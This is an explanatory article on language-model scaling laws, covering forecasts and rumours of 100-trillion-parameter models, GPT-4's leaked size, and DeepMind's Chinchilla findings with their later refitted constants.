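With 300 billion tokens, this gives a loss of about 1.66 for a model of GPT-3's size and 1.53 for one with 100 trillion parameters, an improvement of 8%. An infinitely large model would reach 1.52. The compute law predicts a 27% fall in loss for the 570-fold increase in compute that the 100-trillion-parameter model would need. But that law assumes that the amount of training text grows with the model, so its prediction can't be relied on if the text stays at 300 billion tokens.

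### The conflict between the trends

Following the allocation rule would only have postponed this problem. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their trends for compute and text could not both continue. Under the rule, text (D) grows with compute (C) as C^0.27. If loss falls with text as D^−0.095, it can fall only as about C^−0.03 once text is the limit, but the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.050. On a logarithmic chart, the two trends are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the amount of text allows.

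The paper placed the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, with a stated uncertainty of an order of magnitude in either direction. The estimate is sensitive to the paper's constants. For a budget of one petaflop/s-day, the rule gives 20 billion tokens in one part of the paper and 40 billion in another. Using 20 billion puts the crossing at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days, while using 40 billion puts it at about 107,000.

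At least one of the laws had to fail at or before this point. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might mark the best performance that models of this design could reach, because by then the models would have extracted all the reliable information in the text. The loss of 1.7 would then be a rough estimate of how unpredictable language is.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), a follow-up, found the same conflict in models that generate small images. Changing the exponent for model size by 5% moved the crossing a long way. The paper proposed that larger models would learn from each token more efficiently until one pass over the text was enough to learn everything they could from it. From then on, the amount of text would limit how far the loss could fall, and the best split between model size and text might change.

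By late 2021, Megatron-Turing NLG had used about 9,900 petaflop/s-days of compute, almost exactly the amount at the estimated crossing. It had only about half the parameters and a quarter of the training text projected for that point.

A model with 100 trillion parameters would have been far beyond the point where the compute law and the law for text cross. The allocation rule pairs that size with about 1.3 trillion tokens and a compute budget some 500 times larger than at the crossing. The compute law then predicts a loss of 1.23, but the law for text puts the minimum loss with that many tokens at 1.43. Under the allocation rule, reaching such sizes by growing models tenfold a year would also have required about 23 times as much compute each year, since the amount of text has to increase too.

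The formulas therefore did not support extending the trend in model size that far. Kaplan and colleagues added that they had no solid theory behind any of the formulas, which made it hard to know when to trust them. They also cautioned that they had not tried higher learning rates, meaning larger adjustments per step, in runs that stopped early. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the rule favored larger models partly because of how the 2020 experiments had lowered the learning rate during training.

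## Projections and rumours of trillion-parameter models, and how they turned out

From 2020 to 2022, several people predicted when models with 10 trillion or 100 trillion parameters would appear. No developer had announced a trained dense model of either size by the end of 2023. Two of the forecasts still count as correct because their graders accepted demonstrations of training software.

### Huang's forecast of 100 trillion parameters by 2023

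In April 2021, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months, and that Nvidia expected multi-trillion-parameter models in 2022 and "100 trillion plus parameter models by 2023" (Rev, *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12*, 2021). As a "very loose comparison", he added that the human brain has about 125 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

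Huang's slide, published by NVIDIA, plotted seven models on a logarithmic axis. The smallest was ELMo, a language model from February 2018 with 94 million parameters, and the largest was GPT-3, which came out 27 months later and is about 1,860 times larger. That is 10.9 doublings, or one every 2.5 months, so Huang's rate matches a line from the first point to the last. A line ending at Turing-NLG, which came out three months before GPT-3, gives a doubling every 3.2 months. Huang also said that models had grown 3,000-fold in three years, starting from a Google model with 65 million parameters, which is a doubling every 3.1 months.

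Model growth was already behind the faster rate when he gave it. Ten and a half months had passed since GPT-3, and at 2.5 months per doubling the largest dense model would have had about 3 trillion parameters, but GPT-3 was still the largest. Google had presented a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but the slide showed only dense ones.

In 2022 the largest dense model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and no multi-trillion-parameter model entered general use. In 2023 the largest widely used model was probably OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI has never published the model's size. The leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is less than a fiftieth of Huang's forecast, even though it includes all the parameters of a sparse model.

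Huang had a commercial interest in the trend. He used the forecast to introduce Nvidia's Megatron software and said a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Selene, the company's supercomputer. Customers around the world would therefore need many more such machines.

### How the date depends on the growth rate

A projection of this kind needs only a starting size and a growth rate. A model with 100 trillion parameters is 571 times the size of GPT-3, so if sizes grow by a factor g each year, the number of years to reach it is

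log(571) / log(g)

This is the same as 9.2 doublings. Each month added to the doubling time therefore delays the date by about nine months.

Like Huang, the chip industry analyst Linley Gwennap fitted a steep rate. In the same month, he said that language models were growing about 40-fold a year, according to an article from the engineering institution IET. That equals the rate of growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The table extrapolates from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in May 2020, using his rate and several others.

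| Basis for the rate | Growth per year | Years to 100 trillion | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3, or Gwennap's estimate | 40-fold | 1.7 | early 2022 |
| Doubling every 2.5 months (Huang) | 28-fold | 1.9 | spring 2022 |
| The common rule of tenfold a year | 10-fold | 2.8 | early 2023 |
| One line through all systems, 2018 to 2022 (Villalobos and colleagues) | 8-fold | 3.1 | mid-2023 |
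| GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG | 2.2-fold | about 8 | mid-2028 |
| GPT-3 to PaLM | 1.8-fold | about 11 | early 2031 |

The dates span nine years, although every rate describes models from the same short period. Most of the spread comes from GPT-3, because a line ending there is very steep and one starting there is nearly flat. Growth at Huang's own rate from GPT-3's release gives spring 2022, so he must have used a slower rate or a later starting point to get 2023.

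Nobody could have calculated the last two rates in April 2021. But Epoch AI's estimate from the same year, a doubling every 4 to 8 months, places 100 trillion parameters between mid-2023 and mid-2026. A forecaster who used it would have given a three-year window instead of a single date.

100 trillion parameters probably became a popular target partly because it is close to estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain. Several people who mentioned such models called them "brain-scale". A synapse and a parameter both set the strength of a connection, but nothing in the scaling laws makes that number special.

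### The prediction of a 10-trillion-parameter model

Ian Hogarth and Nathan Benaich, two technology investors, ended their annual survey of AI with predictions for the next twelve months. In 2020 they predicted that someone would build the first dense model with 10 trillion parameters, 57 times the size of GPT-3.

Hogarth and Benaich (2021) reviewed this prediction a year later in *State of AI Report*. They wrote that Microsoft had demonstrated it could train models with up to 32 trillion parameters, but that it was unclear whether such models could learn better representations than existing large ones. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), State of AI Report's online scorecard of every prediction since 2018, grades this one a hit. It cites the same demonstration but leaves out both the doubt and the word "dense".

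The grade is generous, because in the month of the review Microsoft and Nvidia presented Megatron-Turing NLG as the world's largest generative language model, and it was about a nineteenth of the predicted size. Microsoft would be unlikely to have described it that way if it had already trained a useful dense model with 10 trillion parameters.

By 2022 the survey's predictions had shifted from parameter counts to the amount of training text. One was that a leading language model would be trained on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. State of AI Report also grades this prediction as correct, because GPT-4 was reportedly trained on about 13 trillion tokens. That figure, which did not come from OpenAI, is 9.3 times Chinchilla's.

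### Two essays that expected the trend to run into trouble

In October 2021, a few days after the Megatron-Turing NLG announcement, Julien Simon wrote that language models had been growing tenfold a year and that this was "starting to look like another Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At tenfold a year, model sizes were doubling about seven times as fast.

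Simon's essay for Hugging Face, *Large Language Models*, argued against continuing the trend towards larger models and gave no date for any future size. He estimated that reproducing Megatron-Turing NLG would cost close to $100 million in hardware and hosting, and asked which organisations could justify that. He thought the improvement in test scores was too small for the cost and the carbon emissions. He recommended smaller models, such as T0, which outperformed GPT-3 on many tasks with a sixteenth of the parameters.

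He correctly expected developers to find more efficient ways to improve models than increasing parameter counts tenfold each year, but he was wrong to doubt that anyone would have a business reason to spend so much. GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million to train (Fortune, 2023), and OpenAI sold access to it widely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published a more detailed forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021. It is a fictional history that he wrote year by year, asking at each step what would plausibly follow. In his account, the large models of 2022 are similar in size to GPT-3. The biggest models of 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, take a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and look hard to surpass. For 2024 he wrote, "We don't see anything substantially bigger." He imagined companies spending their money on refining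 the models they have.

His entry for 2025 doesn't fit with this. He wrote that making models bigger is no longer fashionable because "They are trillions of parameters big already," but nothing in his entries for the two preceding years takes the largest model from half a trillion parameters to several trillion. The essay therefore predicts a pause in growth but keeps a remnant of the older trend. Kokotajlo told the journalist Clara Collier that the "trillions" came from extrapolating recent growth, after he had looked at work by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Collier also pointed out that developers did train some bigger models in 2024, and he agreed (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

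The scenario did better on the relation between size and compute. Kokotajlo put the largest training run by 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 160 times GPT-3's compute, for models only three times GPT-3's size. If the largest model was dense and had half a trillion parameters, this compute would be enough to train it on about 17 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as many as GPT-3. Kokotajlo didn't state a number of tokens, and the models in his scenario also learned from images and video, so he may not have intended this exact ratio. Still, by his numbers, most of the extra compute would go into something other than parameters.

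The accuracy of his half-trillion-parameter projection depends on how GPT-4's parameters are counted. It is less than a third of the model's leaked total but about twice the number reportedly used for each token.

### The Metaculus questions

*Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020) is a question on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. It opened on 22 February 2020, when the largest dense model was Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters. Parameter counts would have had to grow about 4.4-fold a year to reach 100 trillion by the deadline.

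The 203 forecasters together put the chance at 90%. The question resolved Yes on 28 March 2022, almost four years early. A week later Google announced PaLM, then the largest dense language model, which was still about 185 times too small to meet the question's threshold.

Metaculus gives no reason for the resolution, but judging by the date and the number, it was probably based on BaGuaLu, a Chinese system for training very large models on a supercomputer. Ma, He and colleagues presented the system in *BaGuaLu* at a computing conference in the spring of 2022. They ran it on the New Generation Sunway, using more than 37 million processor cores, and trained models with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ operations per second. They also reported that it "has the capability to train 174-trillion-parameter models", a size they compared with the number of synapses in the brain.

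The researchers were demonstrating that their software could hold and update 174 trillion parameters, which is different from fully training a model of that size. Their summary of the results gives no loss or test score for any of the models. A dense model with 174 trillion parameters would need 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3. At the reported speed of 10¹⁸ operations a second, that would take almost ten years, though a sparse model would take less time.

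The forecasters who said Yes were therefore right about the question as it was eventually judged. But most readers would have wanted to know how large useful models had become, and the result is little evidence of that. Anyone who took the 90% to mean that developers would soon be using 100-trillion-parameter models would have been badly misled.

Parameter counts are prone to this problem because parameters are easy to create. Software can fill a computer's memory with random numbers, connect them as a network and run a few training steps. The result has as many parameters as the memory can hold, but it skips the months of training that account for almost all the expense of a real model. A question that also required the model to train on 300 billion tokens, or to beat GPT-3's loss, would have been much harder to satisfy with a demonstration.

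The State of AI Report's prediction has the same weakness, though the report at least acknowledged this at first, stating that the 32-trillion-parameter models might be no better than existing ones.

A stricter question, Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), followed on 25 January 2023. It had the same deadline as the first but excluded sparse models. At one point, 35 forecasters put the probability at 28%. By about the end of October 2025, with roughly twice as many forecasters, the probability had fallen to 15%.

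No developer had announced a dense model near that size by the deadline of 1 January 2026, so on the public evidence the answer is No. Even a 15% chance was high, with two months left, for a model that would have needed thousands of chips just to store. Some forecasters may have allowed for another technical demonstration, since one had apparently settled the first question. Others may not have updated their estimates.

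A third question, Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model*, covers models of any type trained before 2030. The median forecast was about 2,080 trillion in late 2024 and had halved to about 1,010 trillion a year later. The middle half of the forecasts then ran from 190 trillion to 7,010 trillion, a 37-fold range. The later median is ten times the size that Huang had expected by 2023, though a sparse model or another demonstration like BaGuaLu might reach it.

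### The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters

The most widely repeated claim about a future model's size came from a single remark by Andrew Feldman, chief executive of Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips. In August 2021 the company announced a way to link 192 of its computers to run a network with 120 trillion parameters. Feldman told Will Knight of Wired, for the article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years.

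Feldman had some access to OpenAI. Cerebras had spoken with OpenAI's engineers, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested in Cerebras. But Feldman also had a product to promote. In the same week he told VentureBeat (2021) that his company was extending the limit on model size by two orders of magnitude, to "brain-scale neural networks". A 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4 would have been an ideal use for a machine built to hold 120 trillion. Cerebras had tested the machine only with "synthetic parameters", and Feldman acknowledged that no model of that size existed.

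In September 2021 a technology writer claimed in a headline that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, 500 times as many as GPT-3. The article drew about 100,000 readers, mostly through Google searches. He later traced the rumour in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* and took part of the blame. His headline had dropped Feldman's "about", and his text had changed "several years" to "a few years". He also came to suspect that Feldman might have been thinking of a later model. In October 2021 Simon wrote in his essay that GPT-4 "is expected to have about 100 trillion parameters".

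Altman had already denied it by then. In September 2021 he spoke at an online meeting of about 250 people, most of them from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks. He said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. He expected progress to come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more careful fine-tuning. He also said that a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for that size with GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI* reported these remarks from one attendee's written summary. No recording exists, and the forum removed the summary at Altman's request, so the source for the denial is much weaker than a public statement.

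The writer who had helped spread the rumour published a correction in April 2022 and added a notice to his original article. The correction had about 200,000 views, twice as many as the article, but it did not stop the rumour.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a chart showing GPT-3 as a small circle and GPT-4 as an enormous one spread across social media. Two posts with such charts had 5 million views between them. One, from 11 January 2023, claimed that GPT-4 would "make ChatGPT look like a toy" and gave the sizes as 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 100 trillion for GPT-4. People could understand the chart without knowing anything about neural networks, but it implied that a model with 571 times as many parameters would be better by roughly the same factor, which no scaling law supported.

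Later that month an interviewer asked Altman about the chart. He called it "complete bullshit" and said that people were "begging to be disappointed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the chart. In reporting the denial, The Hindu confused parameters with training text and described the chart as a comparison of how much data the two models had trained on.

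OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but did not disclose its size. In April, Altman told an audience at MIT that he thought "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". Fortune reported that he would be happy with fewer parameters, or several smaller models working together, if that increased capability.

### Testing the rumour with arithmetic

A reader in 2021 could have checked Feldman's number against published facts about hardware and training. Training a 100-trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter would take 1.6 petabytes of memory, not counting activations. That is eight times the 200 terabytes needed to store the model.

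According to Huang's keynote, the largest system that Nvidia offered, a DGX SuperPOD, had 90 terabytes of chip memory and cost $60 million in its full version. A developer would need 18 of them, costing more than $1 billion, just to hold the model in memory during training.

Eighteen systems would also be far too slow. Selene consisted of four SuperPODs and, by Huang's estimate, needed three to four months for a trillion-parameter model. A dense model a hundred times larger would take Selene 25 to 33 years on the same amount of text. To finish within a year, a developer would need 100 to 133 SuperPODs, which would cost about $6 billion to $8 billion. The developer would have had to invest that amount first, though only part of it would count as the cost of the model, since the machines could be used for other work afterwards.

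The training text is a further problem. On GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, the model would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and, by the 2020 formulas, would barely improve on GPT-3's loss. Researchers concluded in 2022 that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For 100 trillion parameters that means 2,000 trillion tokens, about 850 times the entire collection of text that DeepMind had gathered for Gopher. The training compute is then

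6 × 10¹⁴ × (2 × 10¹⁵) = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

or nearly 4 million times as much as GPT-3 used. A machine running at 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the speed of the BaGuaLu test, would need 38,000 years.

These results rule out a dense model, but Feldman didn't say the model would be dense. If each token used only 1% of the parameters, the active count would be 1 trillion, and training on 300 billion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than PaLM used a year later. The model would still need as much memory as a dense one. A sparse GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters was therefore possible in principle but would have been extremely awkward to train and run. Altman's denial in September 2021 was better evidence against it than these calculations.

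### GPT-4's leaked size

The figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 comes from a July 2023 report by SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry. Details of the report soon leaked on social media, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised them. The report described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token. The experts alone account for 16 × 111 = 1,776 billion parameters, which is roughly consistent with the reported total.

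SemiAnalysis also explained why a model of this size would have to be sparse. To produce a token, the chips must read from memory every parameter that the token uses. For a dense model with a trillion parameters of 2 bytes each, that is 2 terabytes per token, or about 67 terabytes a second to give a user 33 tokens a second. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the fastest available in a server at the time, could read only about 27 terabytes a second. The firm put the practical limit for such a server at about 300 billion parameters in the largest blocks of each layer. OpenAI was offering GPT-4 at human reading speed for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, on older chips. With a dense model of 100 trillion parameters, the chips would have had to read 200 terabytes for every token.

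The leak is plausible but unconfirmed. According to The Decoder, it mostly agreed with what others, including the programmer George Hotz, had already said publicly, but these accounts may share a source. In March 2024 Huang showed a slide that mentioned a 1.8-trillion-parameter model called "GPT-MoE". Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* noted that many viewers took it to be GPT-4. Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips and could well have known the true size, but it could also have taken the number from the leak. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the number.

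If the leak is right, whether Altman's 2021 description was accurate depends on which parameters one counts. GPT-4 has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 in total, which contradicts "not much larger". But the two experts that handle each token have 222 billion parameters between them, only about a quarter more than all of GPT-3. The full active count is somewhat higher, because the layers also contain some parameters that every token uses. With the reported 13 trillion tokens, the two experts alone would account for about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, 55 times GPT-3's total, which fits Altman's statement that the new model would need much more compute.

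From 175 billion parameters in May 2020 to the leaked total of 1.8 trillion in March 2023, model sizes grew about 2.3-fold a year, close to the 2.2-fold rate between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG. The number of active parameters grew by roughly a tenth each year.

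## The 2022 finding that large models were trained on too little text

In March 2022 DeepMind published scaling experiments that contradicted OpenAI's allocation rule. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute grows, so a model twice as large should be trained on twice as much text. By their estimate, the best model for a given compute budget is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Megatron-Turing NLG on only 0.5. DeepMind tested the finding by training a model called Chinchilla, which beat much larger models on nearly every test.

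### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. They wanted to know how the best model size and the best number of tokens grow with compute, which comes down to two exponents, a and b:

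N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

The DeepMind team estimated these exponents in three ways.

For the training-curve method, the team trained each of a fixed set of model sizes four times, with the longest run covering 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. Each run gave a curve of loss against compute used. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the team picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count. Lines fitted to these points gave a = 0.50 and b = 0.50.

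For the fixed-compute method, the researchers chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one. Smaller models received more tokens, so every run at a given budget used the same amount of compute. At each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too little text. The best sizes for the nine budgets gave a = 0.49 and b = 0.51.

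The formula method fits a single equation for the loss to the final results of all these runs. It gave a = 0.46 and b = 0.54.

| Estimate | a | b | Growth in parameters for 10 times the compute | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1-fold | 3.2-fold |
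| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9-fold | 3.5-fold |

The fixed-compute method gave similar exponents on other text. The exponent a was 0.50 for C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 for code from GitHub.

The team also compared the two rules at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI's rule gave an optimal model size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the training-curve method gave 2.86 billion. The researchers trained one model close to each size, with the same depth-to-width ratio, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

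### Twenty tokens per parameter

If parameters and tokens grow by the same factor, their ratio stays constant. The training-curve method gives between 20 and 22 tokens per parameter for every model size from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this result.

The table gives the paper's projections for three large models. The compute column belongs to the training-curve method.

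| Parameters | Tokens (training curves) | Compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to Gopher | Tokens (fixed compute) | Tokens (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 221 | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 22,516 | 292.0 trillion | 1,425.5 trillion |

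A model of GPT-3's size should therefore be trained on about 12 times as much text as GPT-3 was. (The paper's main text gives slightly higher figures for this size, 4.2 trillion tokens and 4.41 × 10²⁴ FLOP.) Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for any developer with less than about 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, which was more than any published model had used. The dense 10-trillion-parameter model that two investors had predicted in 2020 would need about 92 times as much text as DeepMind had collected for Gopher.

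All the methods except the formula give similar results in the first row, but their estimates diverge as the models grow. For 10 trillion parameters, the formula gives nearly seven times as many tokens as the training curves do. The largest model in the experiments had only 16 billion parameters, and small differences in an exponent have large effects when extrapolated that far. Much of this gap comes from an error in fitting the formula, which other researchers found two years later.

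### Chinchilla and Gopher

DeepMind had used about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The three methods gave 40 to 70 billion parameters as the best size for that amount of compute. DeepMind chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide, which gives it a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

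The two models took about the same compute to train. The 6 × N × D formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, or 17% more.

| Test (% correct) | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | – |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 | – | – |
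| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3 | 71.6 | – | – |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory, 64 examples) | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |

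Chinchilla had a large lead over Gopher, a model four times its size, on tests of knowledge and reading, but little or no lead on some tests of common sense. It scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On average, 73 forecasters had predicted that the best model in June 2023 would score 63.4% on MMLU. Chinchilla exceeded that score 15 months earlier.

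Besides size and amount of text, Chinchilla differed from Gopher in its training setup. DeepMind used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. In a trial with 680-million-parameter models, this setup clearly beat Gopher's, so it probably contributed to Chinchilla's lead. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave less weight to text-prediction tests and more to MMLU and BIG-bench, where they considered such overlap less of a concern.

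These were also the only two comparable runs at this scale. They show that training 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens was a much better use of the compute than training 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, but not whether 50 or 100 billion parameters would have been better still.

### The loss formula

The formula method assumes that the loss is a sum of three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

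E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It represents how unpredictable the text itself is. A / N^α is the additional loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the additional loss from training on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues published these constants:

E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28

For Gopher, the size term is 406.4 / (280 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 0.052, and the text term is 410.7 / (300 × 10⁹)^0.28 = 0.251. Adding 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.993.

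| Model | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Megatron-Turing NLG has nearly twice Gopher's parameters and used about 1.7 times as much compute, but its predicted loss is only 0.002 lower. Its size term is smaller than Gopher's, but training on slightly less text cancels most of that gain. Chinchilla has the largest size term of the three, but its additional training text lowers its predicted loss by more than its smaller size raises it. These losses measure how well each model would predict DeepMind's text, split into DeepMind's tokens, so they aren't comparable with losses from the 2020 formulas.

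The best split follows from the formula. With compute fixed, making a model 1% larger leaves about 1% fewer tokens. The size term then falls by α percent of its value, and the text term rises by β percent of its value. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

For Gopher, the left side is 0.34 × 0.052 = 0.018 and the right side is 0.28 × 0.251 = 0.070. An extra 1% of text would have lowered its loss about four times as much as an extra 1% of parameters.

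Replacing D with C / (6N) and solving for N gives the best size and, from it, the best number of tokens:

N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β))

D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α / (α + β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. If β is smaller than α, as in the published constants, each additional order of magnitude of compute raises the best ratio. This is why the formula demands so much text for the largest models.

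### The refitted constants

The published formula does not quite support Chinchilla's own design. For Gopher's compute, it recommends a model of about 40 billion parameters trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, calculate that the formula implies a ratio of about 70.

They reconstructed 245 of the DeepMind runs from a chart in the 2022 paper. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss, to within about 0.01. They set aside five runs with very little text per parameter and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

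E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658

The reconstruction introduces some noise, but their constants fit the data far better than the published ones. Most of the original misfit came from rounding. Comments in the 2022 paper's source file give β as 0.2849, and rounding this to 0.28 increases the text term by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

The remaining misfit arose because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values. One of the lead researchers confirmed the mistake. The mistake also explains the paper's implausibly narrow range for the exponent a, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

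With the refitted constants, the best model for Chinchilla's compute has 73 billion parameters and trains on 1.34 trillion tokens, about 18 per parameter. This is almost exactly what DeepMind built. The refit corrects the formula and strengthens the main finding, because all three methods now agree.

The refitted formula also shows how uncertain the rule is at large scale. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Many other researchers had already used the faulty constants. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of inference costs and carbon footprints, a popular blog post about running out of training data, and several of Epoch AI's own analyses.

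### Could an infinitely large model have beaten Chinchilla?

A well-known claim about these results is that no model trained on 300 billion tokens, however large, could have matched Chinchilla. We can check this with the formula. The size term is zero for an infinitely large model, so its loss is E + B / D^β.

The table gives the losses predicted using the published constants, the unrounded constants from the source file, and the refitted constants. It also includes the projected model with 100 trillion parameters.

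| Model | Tokens | Published | Unrounded | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 300 billion | 1.993 | 1.967 | 2.000 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 270 billion | 1.991 | 1.964 | 1.995 |
| 100 trillion parameters | 300 billion | 1.948 | 1.921 | 1.956 |
| Infinitely large | 300 billion | 1.941 | 1.914 | 1.949 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The claim is probably false. It holds by a margin of 0.004 with the published constants, but only because they are rounded. With DeepMind's unrounded constants, the infinite model beats Chinchilla by 0.007, and with the refitted constants, by 0.025.

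The practical conclusion still holds, because Chinchilla has a lower predicted loss than Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG with every set of constants. With the refitted constants, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla's loss.

A model with 100 trillion parameters would take about 300 times Chinchilla's compute to train, and its loss would be only 0.018 lower than Chinchilla's. The same compute could instead train a model with 1.4 trillion parameters on 22 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.87.

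These figures may still overstate how well the 100-trillion-parameter model would perform, because the formula fits worst for models trained on very little text per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. No model in these experiments had anywhere near 100 trillion parameters.

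### Why the 2020 exponents were different

OpenAI and DeepMind trained similar kinds of models, but their rules gave very different model sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment. Developers usually lower it gradually so that it is small by the end of training. OpenAI had planned its standard runs for about 130 billion tokens and used losses measured partway through, when the learning rate was still high, to represent shorter runs. A run planned to end at that point would have had a lower loss, so the 2020 data overstated the loss that short runs could reach.

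Hoffmann and colleagues showed that loss was noticeably higher when the planned schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. They did not show that this changes the exponents, and two studies from 2024 found that it barely changes them.

#### Counting parameters

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to how the two teams counted parameters. OpenAI had left out embeddings, the tables for tokens and positions, while DeepMind had included them. Embeddings make up a tiny share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a small model's.

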